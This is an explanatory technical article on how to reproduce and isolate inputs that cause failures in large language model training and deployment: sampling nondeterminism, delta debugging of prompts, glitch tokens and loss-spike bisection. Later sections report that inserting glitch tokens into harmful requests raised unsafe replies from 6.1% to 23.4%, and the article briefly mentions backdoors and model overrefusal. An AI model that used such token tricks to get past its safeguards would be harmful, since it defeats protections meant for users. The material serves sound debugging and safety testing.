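# Detecting inputs that reproducibly trigger unsafe behaviour in large AI training and deployment

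## What it means for an input to trigger unsafe behaviour reproducibly

Some inputs make a large AI model fail, and fail again when someone reruns them. Such an input may be a batch of training text that makes a training run break down, or a prompt that gets a finished chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Two groups look for these inputs and mostly publish separately: reliability engineers, who keep training runs going on thousands of processors, and safety testers, who look for situations in which a trained model does harm. Both need to be able to reproduce a failure, because otherwise it is hard to trace the cause and there is no good way to tell whether a fix has worked.

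### How developers build and serve a large model

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) is. The computation uses billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the training software has the model predict each next token in a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, updates the parameters, and moves on to the next batch. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and training state from which the run can restart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.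 The chips divide each batch among themselves and combine their gradients before updating the parameters, so a wrong number from one chip affects the whole model.

Pretraining produces a base model that continues text, and later stages turn it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with an openly documented recipe, describes more pretraining on selected data and longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning, in the common variant that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, uses pairs of responses in which one counts as better. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides Olmo 3's reinforcement learning into two jobs, a generator that has the model produce outputs and a trainer that updates the parameters on them.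 Before the update, a grader, which is a program or model, scores each output. The grader can be a fixed rule that checks the answer to a maths problem, but for a polite refusal it is usually another model. Because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, faults can also start at this stage.

Engineers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance restarted training 9,582 times over three months to change code or data, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A new failure after such a restart has several possible causes.

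A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed between updates, and the model is one part of a larger system that filters its inputs and outputs. An agent is a system of this kind in which software turns the model's outputs into actions, such as running code or querying a database, and feeds the results back to the model.

What makes served models awkward to test is the way they choose tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. The model gives them raw scores $z$ of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

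$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software draws one token at random in these proportions, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. Suppose that denying the request is the failure. With the same input and parameters, it happens in about 2 in 100 runs at $T=1$, about 1 in 1,000 at $T=0.5$ and nearly 8 in 100 at $T=2$.

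### Inputs, triggers and failure rates

"Input" covers things of very different size: a training example, a batch of them, a prompt, or an agent's whole task setting. The last is easy to underestimate. Hydari and Iqbal write an agent's state as

$$S = (G, C, M, \mathsf{Tools}, E),$$

the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the tools on offer, and the environment, which includes files, databases and the clock. If the user types the same request and a database row has changed in between, the agent has received a different input.

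Unsafe behaviour here means an output or action that does harm, or would do harm if someone acted on it, such as working malware or a deleted database. A drop in quality alone does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of maths problems on which accuracy can drop significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information. The input causes the drop, but it puts nobody in danger. Most training failures are not unsafe behaviour either. A run that collapses wastes money and processor time, but it becomes a safety matter only if somebody shows that the damaged model behaves harmfully.

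Whether a behaviour counts as unsafe depends on the setting. An invented fact can do more harm in a medical record than in a pub quiz. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) grades failures by consequence, from minor to catastrophic, and acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Testers therefore benefit from writing down what will count as a failure before they run anything.

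A trigger is the input, or the part of an input, whose presence makes a given failure occur or become much more likely. Showing that a phrase is a trigger therefore requires running the prompt both with and without it. The trigger is seldom the defect itself. It usually activates what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, which may be in the parameters, the code or a chip. Removing the trigger from the test does not fix that fault. A backdoor is the deliberate version, a behaviour that someone planted in a model to appear only with its trigger. Nobody can list all the triggers, because there are too many possible inputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens, and real prompts are much longer.

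The failure rate is the share of runs that end in the failure. It can be measured over repeated runs of one input or over runs of a set of inputs, and a percentage alone doesn't show which. A rate of 2% over a hundred prompts might come from two prompts that fail every time or from a hundred prompts that each fail one time in fifty, and these two cases need quite different fixes.

A failure is reproducible if it recurs at a measurable rate when the same input runs again under stated conditions. The wrongly denied refund qualifies at 1.9%, although someone who ran the prompt ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no failure.

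### Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs

Since the 1980s, software engineers have called the two extremes Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's model of the atom, fails every time on the same input. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, disappears or changes when someone tries to study it. Its typical causes are the timing between two processes or a passing device fault. Restarting the program usually gets past a Heisenbug but never a Bohrbug, and engineers still use this in large training runs. When ByteDance's diagnostic tests find nothing, its software restarts the job. Wan and colleagues report that such retries recovered 22.70% of failures across 19 large jobs.

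Retrying an input once is a poor test of whether it reproducibly triggers unsafe behaviour in a served model. A harmful answer that occurs in 2% of runs will look like a Heisenbug, because it will probably be gone on the second attempt. But the 2% rate is a property of that input and model under those settings, so the answer will almost certainly recur within the next few hundred runs.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the top-scoring token, but outputs can still vary between runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs from gpt-4o-mini and about 9% from llama3.1-8b. Both models are small and old by now, and the outputs overlapped heavily in wording, so the figures don't show how often the behaviour itself would change. The causes are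 not specific to these models, though. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), tiny rounding differences in the processors' arithmetic can change which token is picked, and that changes the text that follows.

A worse problem is that testing at temperature zero can miss failures that customers encounter. In the toy example, the top-scoring token is the order lookup, so at temperature zero the agent never denies the refund and the tester records no failures. Customers' requests run at $T=1$, where the agent denies the refund about one time in fifty. A repeatable test is useful for tracing a cause, but a failure rate only holds for the settings used to measure it.

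### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure comes with a crash, an error message or an alarm, while a silent one only gives a wrong result. Loud failures are far quicker to notice and diagnose. Engineers at ByteDance typically notice them within about a minute and locate the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. More than 10% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted had no such clear signal. These included jobs that hung or slowed down, and one hang took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

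Even those left some trace that a person could notice. A hung job stops making progress, and a loss that turns into NaN ("not a number", the result of invalid arithmetic) is hard to miss. Such a count would not include a fault that changes the parameters slightly and leaves the loss curve looking plausible. The share of faults that are truly silent is therefore unknown, and the count sets no upper limit on it.

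*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains why silent faults are hard to detect automatically. A crash is wrong in any program, but the correct result of a calculation depends on the function, its input and its context, so someone has to write a separate check for each case. Safety testing has the same difficulty, because the serving software treats a reply containing instructions for a weapon like any other completed request. A grader has to read the reply and judge it, and graders sometimes flag harmless replies or pass harmful ones.

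### What the failure follows

A recurring failure may depend on the input, the model version, the software, the machine or chance, and the symptom alone seldom shows which. A NaN loss, for example, can come from problematic data, a bug in the code or a defective processor that computes wrong values without raising an alarm. ByteDance's largest jobs had four such incidents in one month, and Wan and colleagues traced three to the infrastructure and one to the engineers' code.

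Their procedure for a NaN loss shows how to separate the possible causes. After the standard hardware tests, every machine loads the same weights and runs one training step on the same fixed input, and the software compares the results bit by bit. Only the machine varies, so a machine with a deviating result is at fault. If all the results match, the job restarts unchanged, in case the cause was temporary. If it fails again, the software rolls back recent code changes. If that fails too, it replays a reduced version of the job on groups of machines to find the one that reproduces the failure. Rollbacks resolved 9.20% of failures in the 19 large jobs, and only 1.23% needed the group replay.

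ByteDance's procedure, as Wan and colleagues describe it, has no automatic step that swaps the training data. Engineers who suspect a batch stop the run and skip the batch by hand. A run with a bad batch would presumably go through every automatic step and still fail at the end. The table adds the input and the model version to the possible causes that the procedure covers.

| Suspect | What to swap | What to hold fixed | Sign that the failure follows it |
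|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The batch, prompt or recorded task setting, or one part of it | Model version, software, settings, machines | The rate drops with the substitute and recovers with the original |
| Model version | An earlier or later checkpoint or release | Input, software, settings, machines | The same input fails on one version and passes on another |
| Software | Training code, libraries, serving code or the agent's tools | Input, model version, settings, machines | The rate drops after a rollback |
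| Machine | The processors that run the job | Input, model version, software, settings | Some machines give a different result from the rest |
| Chance | Only the random seed | Everything else | The failure comes and goes between otherwise identical runs |

Chance is the last explanation in the table, but in practice it is the first one to check. If an input fails in 2% of runs, one clean run after a code rollback is little evidence that the rollback fixed anything, because 98% of runs were already clean. The engineer therefore has to measure the failure rate both before and after the rollback.

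"Software" here covers more than the model's code. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking that code before training, looked at 18 documented silent training errors and found that such a tool could not catch 15 of them, which arose in places like the data loader, the compiler and the transfers between processors. For an agent, the software row also includes the code that turns the model's text into actions. Holding an agent's input fixed requires recorded tool outputs or a snapshot of the environment because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a live database or web page may return different content the second time.

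People outside the developer can fill in only part of the table. A customer who uses a model over the internet controls the prompt and some settings, but not which machines run the model or what software they use. Providers also change their systems without notice, which is one reason the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommend recording the model version, the configuration and the date. When a prompt stops working a month later, the customer often cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it has changed.

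More than one row can apply to the same failure. If a prompt gets past the safeguards of one release but not the next, the failure depends on both the input and the model version. Wan and colleagues found a hardware fault that depended on the type of data in the calculation, and they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to trace it to particular machines. An engineer who changed only the input might have seen the failure disappear and blamed the data instead of the hardware.

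## Confirming that a failing prompt repeats and finding the part that causes it

Suppose a hospital's software team receives a screenshot in which an assistant told a nurse to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller. The conversation was long, and the assistant had read two documents. When a developer types the nurse's last question into a new window, the assistant answers correctly. She can't conclude much from that, because she may have sent the model a different input, and even if the input was the same, the failure may occur in only some runs.

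### From one bad answer to a failure rate

The developer first has to recover everything the model received: the question, the earlier messages, the text of both documents and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is placed before every conversation by the software. She also needs the exact model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature and any random seed. The assistant's earlier replies are easy to forget, but if she resends only the nurse's messages, the model will write new replies and the last question will follow a different conversation.

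She then reruns the full record. Say that 10 of 50 runs give the wrong dose. The estimated failure rate is 20%, but the true rate could be some way off. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of failures, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 11% to 33%. With 40 failures in 200 runs it would run from 15% to 26%, so four times the work roughly halves the width. Fifty runs are plenty to show that the report was real. They are too few to tell later whether a fix has lowered the rate from 20% to 12%.

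Clean reruns are harder to interpret. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. A hundred clean runs put the rate below about 3%, and 300 put it below about 1%. For short streaks the rule's bound is a little too high. After 10 clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Even after 300 clean runs, a service that answers this question 10,000 times a day could still give the wrong dose about 100 times a day.

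The developer can use the same arithmetic to plan the number of runs. The toy support agent wrongly denied a refund in 1.9% of runs, so the developer would need about 157 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong denial.

Estimating a prompt's failure rate from reruns assumes that the runs are independent and share one failure rate. If the software returns a stored answer each time, a hundred reruns provide no more evidence than one. The failure rate can also change with how busy the server is, which the developer doesn't see.

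### Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee an exact repeat, because computers round numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example with three digits, where 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. On a real machine, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes many long sums for each token. If the order of the additions changes, the scores of candidate tokens shift slightly, and when two are nearly tied, the model can choose the other one.

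Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order of additions to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, in a batch that grows when the server is busy. The small programs that do the sums on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split a sum differently for different batch sizes to keep all the GPU's cores occupied. The same prompt can therefore get different rounding at busy and quiet times, although no information passes between the users. The lab pointed out that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits every time, which doesn't fit the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

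The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are correct, but if the rarer wording had been dangerous, the prompt would have had a failure rate of 0.8% at temperature zero, and a tester would have needed more than 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

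The lab fixed this by writing kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and with these all 1,000 answers were identical. *CoRun* (2026) formally states the condition, called batch invariance, that a request must receive the same output whichever other requests share its batch and wherever it sits among them. The new kernels are slower because some cores stand idle when the batch is small. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after the lab improved one kernel.

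vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source serving programs that the lab names, now both have such a mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) appeared on 22 September, within weeks of the lab's article. According to SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off unless the operator sets a flag. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels vLLM's mode a beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it.

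Operators probably leave these modes off because they are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a single request for a repeatable answer that pushed its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the time per output token under various loads and found that SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as the standard settings, and vLLM's 2.83 to 10.3 times. Their own system keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the choices among them that depend on the batch, so it takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that, with the standard settings, changing only the load changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. As far as these works show, nobody has published a similar count for harmful answers.

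These modes also work above temperature zero, which is their most useful feature for debugging. The server draws tokens with a random seed, and in SGLang's deterministic mode the same seed always gives the same answer. The developer can run the nurse's conversation with seeds 1 to 50, find that seed 17 gives the wrong dose, and replay seed 17 as often as she likes. But if she doesn't set a seed, SGLang uses 42 every time, so 50 reruns produce 50 copies of one answer and the interval computed from them is meaningless.

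A replay is exact only on the same setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs can change answers too. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow over the long intermediate steps they write out. A customer of a hosted service can use these modes only if the provider offers them, and otherwise has to rely on repeat counts. Training runs have their own sources of nondeterminism.

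### Shortening the prompt with delta debugging

The developer now has a conversation that fails in about 20% of runs, but it is thousands of words long. She could delete parts by hand and check whether the failure persists. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a way to automate this, called delta debugging. In one case, printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser. Delta debugging reduced the page to the one line responsible and the 95 recorded user actions to three. The 139 automatic test runs took 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

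The algorithm, called ddmin, first tests each half of the input. Whenever a shorter version fails, ddmin discards the rest and continues from that version. If neither half fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece, and then tests the input with each piece left out in turn. It stops when the pieces can't get any smaller and leaving out any single one makes the failure disappear.

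Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the 2002 paper, works through an eight-part input that fails only if parts 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The table follows the same steps, using eight sentences of the nurse's prompt as the parts and assuming for now that each version of the prompt either always fails or never does.

| Sentences that remain | Wrong dose? | What ddmin does next |
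|---|---|---|
| 1–4; then 5–8 | No | Cuts the prompt into quarters |
| Each quarter alone | No | Leaves out one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | No | Leaves out a different quarter |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | Yes | Drops 3 and 4 for good |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Drops 5 and 6 for good |
| Each of the four alone; then 2, 7, 8 | No | Leaves out a different sentence |
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Drops 2 for good |
| Any two of 1, 7, 8 | No | Stops |

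Splitting the prompt in half would never have found this trigger, because the trigger's sentences are at opposite ends of the prompt. Some of the shorter versions won't make sense, and the model may ask what the user means. Zeller's tests have a separate outcome, "unresolved", for such cases. The algorithm doesn't continue from versions that are unresolved or that pass.

The ddmin algorithm guarantees that removing any single remaining part stops the failure, although the prompt might still fail if two parts were removed at once. The result may therefore not be the shortest failing prompt, since finding that would mean testing all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ parts. ddmin needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, and about $2\log_2 n$ in the best case, where one part alone causes the failure. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the range is from 22 to about four million tests.

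It is therefore better to start with large pieces. Zeller minimised the web page by lines, then by characters. For a conversation, the natural order is documents and messages, then paragraphs, sentences and words. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses ddmin to cut down the worked examples in prompts, mentions hierarchical delta debugging, an established variant of this kind that follows the grammar of the input. The simplest version is to remove one line at a time, which Anthropic has done with a system prompt.

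*DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because some of its wording looks dangerous. It searches for the smallest fragment of the prompt that triggers the refusal, then uses several models to judge whether the request was harmless. Wrongful refusals lower quality but are mostly not unsafe. The same search would work for harmful answers if a grader could recognise them.

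### When the failure occurs only some of the time

Zeller's algorithm expects a definite answer from each test. The nurse's prompt fails in only one run in five, so after a single run of a shortened version the developer would usually conclude that she had removed something essential. She has to replace each test with a group of runs, and count the version as failing if any run in the group fails. With a failure rate of 20%, a group of 14 runs misses the failure with probability

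$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044,$$

or about 4% of the time. In Zeller's count the eight-part example takes 19 tests, so the whole search would need at most $19 \times 14 = 266$ runs. It would need somewhat fewer in practice, because a group can stop at its first failure.

A miss does limited damage. The algorithm keeps a sentence it could have dropped, and may well drop it later through a different deletion. At worst, the final prompt still contains the trigger but is longer than necessary.

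The bigger risk is that the failure rate changes as the prompt gets shorter. A version that contains the whole trigger but has lost some helpful context might fail in 5% of runs instead of 20%, and 14 runs would then miss the failure 49% of the time. Bringing that back to about 4% would take 61 runs per version. If the search stalls on a long prompt, the developer should retest the last few rejected versions with more runs each before concluding that every sentence matters.

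False hits cause worse trouble. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose in 1% of runs even without the trigger. Then 14 runs of a version that has lost the trigger will still include at least one failure 13% of the time, and the algorithm will keep shortening a prompt that no longer contains it. One remedy is to require two failures. With 22 runs per version, that rule misses just under 5% of the time when the trigger causes failures in 20% of runs, and it wrongly accepts a version without the trigger only about 2% of the time.

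Estimating the final prompt's failure rate also requires fresh runs. A developer who has tried many versions is likely to remember the one that failed most often, and its observed failure rate will be partly due to luck. If 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 20% and she runs each 14 times, there is about a 59% chance that at least one fails six or more times, an observed rate of about 43% or higher.

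### Checking that the short prompt shows the original fault

Shortening an input can also change which fault it triggers. Zeller found this when he minimised strings of random characters that had crashed Unix programs. His first test accepted any crash, and it cut inputs of 10,000 or more characters for a program called FLEX to 2,121. He then accepted only crashes at the same place in the program as the original, and the shortest input grew to 6,749 characters. The shorter input had triggered a different failure, and he called this the precision effect.

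A language model has no crash location to compare, so the grader needs a definition of the failure to judge whether a shortened prompt still triggers the same one. If the definition is "gives bad medical advice", the search may end with a prompt that makes the model recommend the wrong drug, which is a separate fault with perhaps a separate cause. If the definition requires the exact wording in the screenshot, hardly any of the prompt can be deleted, because almost every deletion changes the model's wording. For the nurse's case, "states a dose at least five times the maximum for the child's weight" would be about right. Zeller's results show the same trade-off, since a stricter comparison generally leaves a longer input.

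The developer should then return to the original conversation and remove only the sentences that the search found. If the failure doesn't appear in 50 runs, the 3/n rule puts its rate below 6%, compared with 20% before, so those sentences mattered. She could also replace them with harmless text of the same length, in case the failure depended on the length of the conversation. If the sentences trigger the failure in the short prompt but removing them from the original makes no difference, the short prompt has probably exposed a new fault, which may be worth reporting but doesn't explain the nurse's screenshot.

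### Checking whether several prompts share one cause

A team often has many reports and wants to know whether they come from one fault or several. It can shorten each prompt separately and check whether the same fragment recurs. A shared fragment may not be the cause. For example, if every customer's conversation opens with the same system prompt, its wording will appear in failing and working prompts alike. The team therefore has to insert the fragment into prompts that work and replace it in all those that fail. Prompts that still fail after the replacement have some other cause.

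Glitch tokens show how this works when the shared cause is hard to see. A model behaves erratically on these tokens, the best known of which is "SolidGoldMagikarp". The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from its own training data, which may differ from the model's. A string can therefore be common enough in the tokenizer's data to become a token but hardly appear in the model's, so the model never learns what to do with it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call such tokens under-trained and describe a systematic search for them in a wide range of open-weight models.

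They used the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token inside the model. In most models the input embedding of a token that never appears stays small or shrinks towards zero during training, so its length gives it away. Where a model uses the same table for input and output, they instead took the average embedding $u$ of tokens known to be unused and computed each token's distance from it in direction:

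$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A small value marks a token as suspect. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that should make a model repeat the token, and confirmed a token if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. To check the shortlist, they ran the same test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in one model, OLMo v1.7. This confirmed 191 tokens, more than 170 of which were on the shortlist. Across models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

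Comparisons between models helped to establish the cause. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 share a tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J and Phi-2, so the string alone can't be the problem. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had only 10 confirmed tokens among the 993 tested. In StarCoder2, they traced several long under-trained tokens to a single document that demonstrated very long variable names. They had no embeddings to inspect for closed models, so they asked those models to repeat suspicious strings, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. These tests showed wrong and garbled output. Land and Bartolo also raised the concern that the tokens might help someone get around a model's safeguards, but they did not test this.

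The same year, Li and colleagues searched for dense clusters among token embeddings, in a study that *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) says covered seven models and 182,517 tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later tested directly whether a glitch token causes the failure. In its opening example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when asked about "fort awesome" it correctly described an icon library. Adding the space changes both the text and the tokens, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. The paper's method instead replaces the glitch token with a series of shorter tokens that spell out exactly the same characters, so if the failure goes away, the glitch token caused it.

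On ten open-weight models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. The cause of the remaining 15% is unknown, partly because some tokens have no alternative spelling. The study counted any token that a model could not repeat, spell or count the letters of as a glitch token, and these made up between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary. That share doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because miscounting letters is a much milder fault than being unable to produce the token.

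Tang and colleagues also tested safety by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and having another model judge the replies. The judge rated 23.4% of the replies unsafe. Swapping the glitch tokens for other tokens that spell the same text reduced this to 6.1%. Since the wording didn't change, the difference of about 17 percentage points comes from how the tokenizer split it. The remaining 6.1% may have nothing to do with glitch tokens, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests anyway.

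### Keeping the prompt as a regression test

Fixing one input can break others. Before they settled on swapping tokens one at a time, Tang and colleagues tried deleting the tokenizer rules that produce glitch tokens. On one model, Qwen3.8-27B, this repaired 41% of them. But the tokenizer also used the rule for the fragment "rastructure" to build the ordinary word "Infrastructure", so deleting the rule broke that word too. Over 6% of normal tokens broke in this way, and the model ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

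Software teams guard against this with regression tests, which they store and run again after every change. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommended that test software simplify each failing input automatically, so that engineers have a short case from the start. For the nurse's prompt, the team should store both the short version and the full conversation, because a fix may work on only one of them. It should also record the settings, the grader's definition of the failure and the failure rate before the fix. A few paraphrases are worth adding, because otherwise a change that blocks only the exact sentence would pass the test.

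The test should judge the behaviour rather than compare the text with a stored answer. Even engineers who test the serving software have trouble with exact comparison. One vLLM test requires identical output with and without a technique that speeds up generation. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 reports that the test failed occasionally on one type of GPU while passing on others, even with batch invariance switched on.

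The team also has to choose how many times to run each stored prompt. If nobody had fixed anything, the nurse's prompt would still pass 14 runs in a row about 4% of the time. Fourteen runs are therefore enough to detect a fault that has returned at its old rate, but they can't show that the rate is now below 1%, which takes 300 runs without a failure. For 500 stored prompts that would mean 150,000 runs per release, so a team might use 14 runs for routine changes and 300 for a new model version. Requiring zero failures causes trouble with 300 runs, because a prompt with a remaining failure rate of 0.1% fails at least once about 26% of the time. If the team hasn't decided beforehand whether it accepts a rate of 0.1%, somebody will be tempted to rerun the test until it passes.

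## Finding the training batches that destabilise a run

During pretraining there are no finished answers to grade, so engineers watch numbers that the training software logs at every step. The main ones are the loss and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. A loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, is harder to recognise than a NaN because the loss varies from batch to batch even in a healthy run.

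*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares each loss with the recent past:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the typical distance of the losses in that window from $m_t$. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

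Spikes that meet this definition can differ greatly in size and duration. In the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, one spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. Another raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. Engineers call these narrow and wide spikes. Wide spikes can push a model's benchmark results close to random guessing, according to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a model called Ling.

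The gradient norm gives little warning of a spike. In the 375B run, a spike was more likely only within ten steps of a raised norm, and by then the raised norm may have been part of the spike itself. Ten steps is enough time for software to drop an update, but not for an engineer to look at the data.

### Rolling back and skipping batches

The standard response to a wide spike is to stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training, often without the suspect batches. The best-known account comes from Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Chowdhery and colleagues described in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), they saw roughly 20 spikes and recovered by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had triggered each spike. They never found the root cause, as Bekman and Foreman (2024) note in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*.

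According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), the PaLM team tested whether the skipped data was bad by training on the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. If the text alone were at fault, it should have caused spikes from any checkpoint. A batch can therefore cause a spike with some parameter states and not others. Skipping the batch still works because the spike requires both the batch and the parameter state.

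Skipping batches after a rollback also changes both the data and the starting checkpoint, and sometimes the rollback alone is enough to prevent the spike. Near step 199,555, the loss of the 375B K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. By the definition used for prompts, this is a reproducible failure with a rate of 83%, although six attempts leave a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike, presumably on the same batches.

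Rounding is a likely explanation. In a replay from step 199,500, small arithmetic differences have fewer than 40 steps to grow before the instability, so the parameters are almost the same when the run reaches it, whereas a replay from step 196,000 gives them more than 3,500 steps. The deeper rollback got the run past this point, but spikes returned a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before another deeper rollback got it past the instability there.

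### Searching for one batch among 512

If an engineer has 512 suspect batches, she can use bisection to find the one that caused a loss spike. She replays the run from the checkpoint before the first suspect, with half of the suspects replaced by ordinary batches. If the loss spikes again, the batch that caused the spike is among those she kept; otherwise, it is among those she replaced. Each replay halves the list, and since $512 = 2^9$, nine replays leave one batch.

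Nine replays of 512 steps at the 375B model's batch size would use about 155 billion tokens, or 1% of its pretraining tokens. This would take a lot of compute, but it is possible. The search is valid only if a single batch causes the instability and every replay is exact.

Suppose instead that batch 100 moves the parameters into a fragile state and batch 400 then sets off the spike. The table shows what happens if the engineer always keeps the first half of the remaining suspect batches.

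| Replay | Suspects kept | Spike? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–256 | No | Culprit is in 257–512 |
| 2 | 257–384 | No | Culprit is in 385–512 |
| 3 | 385–448 | No | Culprit is in 449–512 |
| 4–8 | Half of the rest each time | No | Culprit is 511 or 512 |
| 9 | 511 | No | Culprit is 512 |

No replay contains both batches, so none of them spikes, and the search wrongly identifies batch 512 as the cause. The same error can occur when batch 400 is the only bad one, if it causes a spike only with the parameters that the original 399 batches produced. Replay 3 includes batch 400, but the substitute batches before it have changed the parameters.

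A tenth replay, with all the original batches restored except number 512, would expose the mistake because the run would still spike. The engineer could then try delta debugging, which can find interacting parts, but with 512 parts its worst case is about 264,000 replays. She could use fewer replays by replacing only the batches just before the spike, a few at a time, so that the parameters stay close to their original values for as long as possible.

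Inexact replays are a separate problem. If the culprit triggers the spike in only five of six replays, as near step 199,538, a quiet replay is weak evidence. For a culprit at a random position, the chance that all nine conclusions are right is

$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac12\right)^9 \approx 0.46.$$

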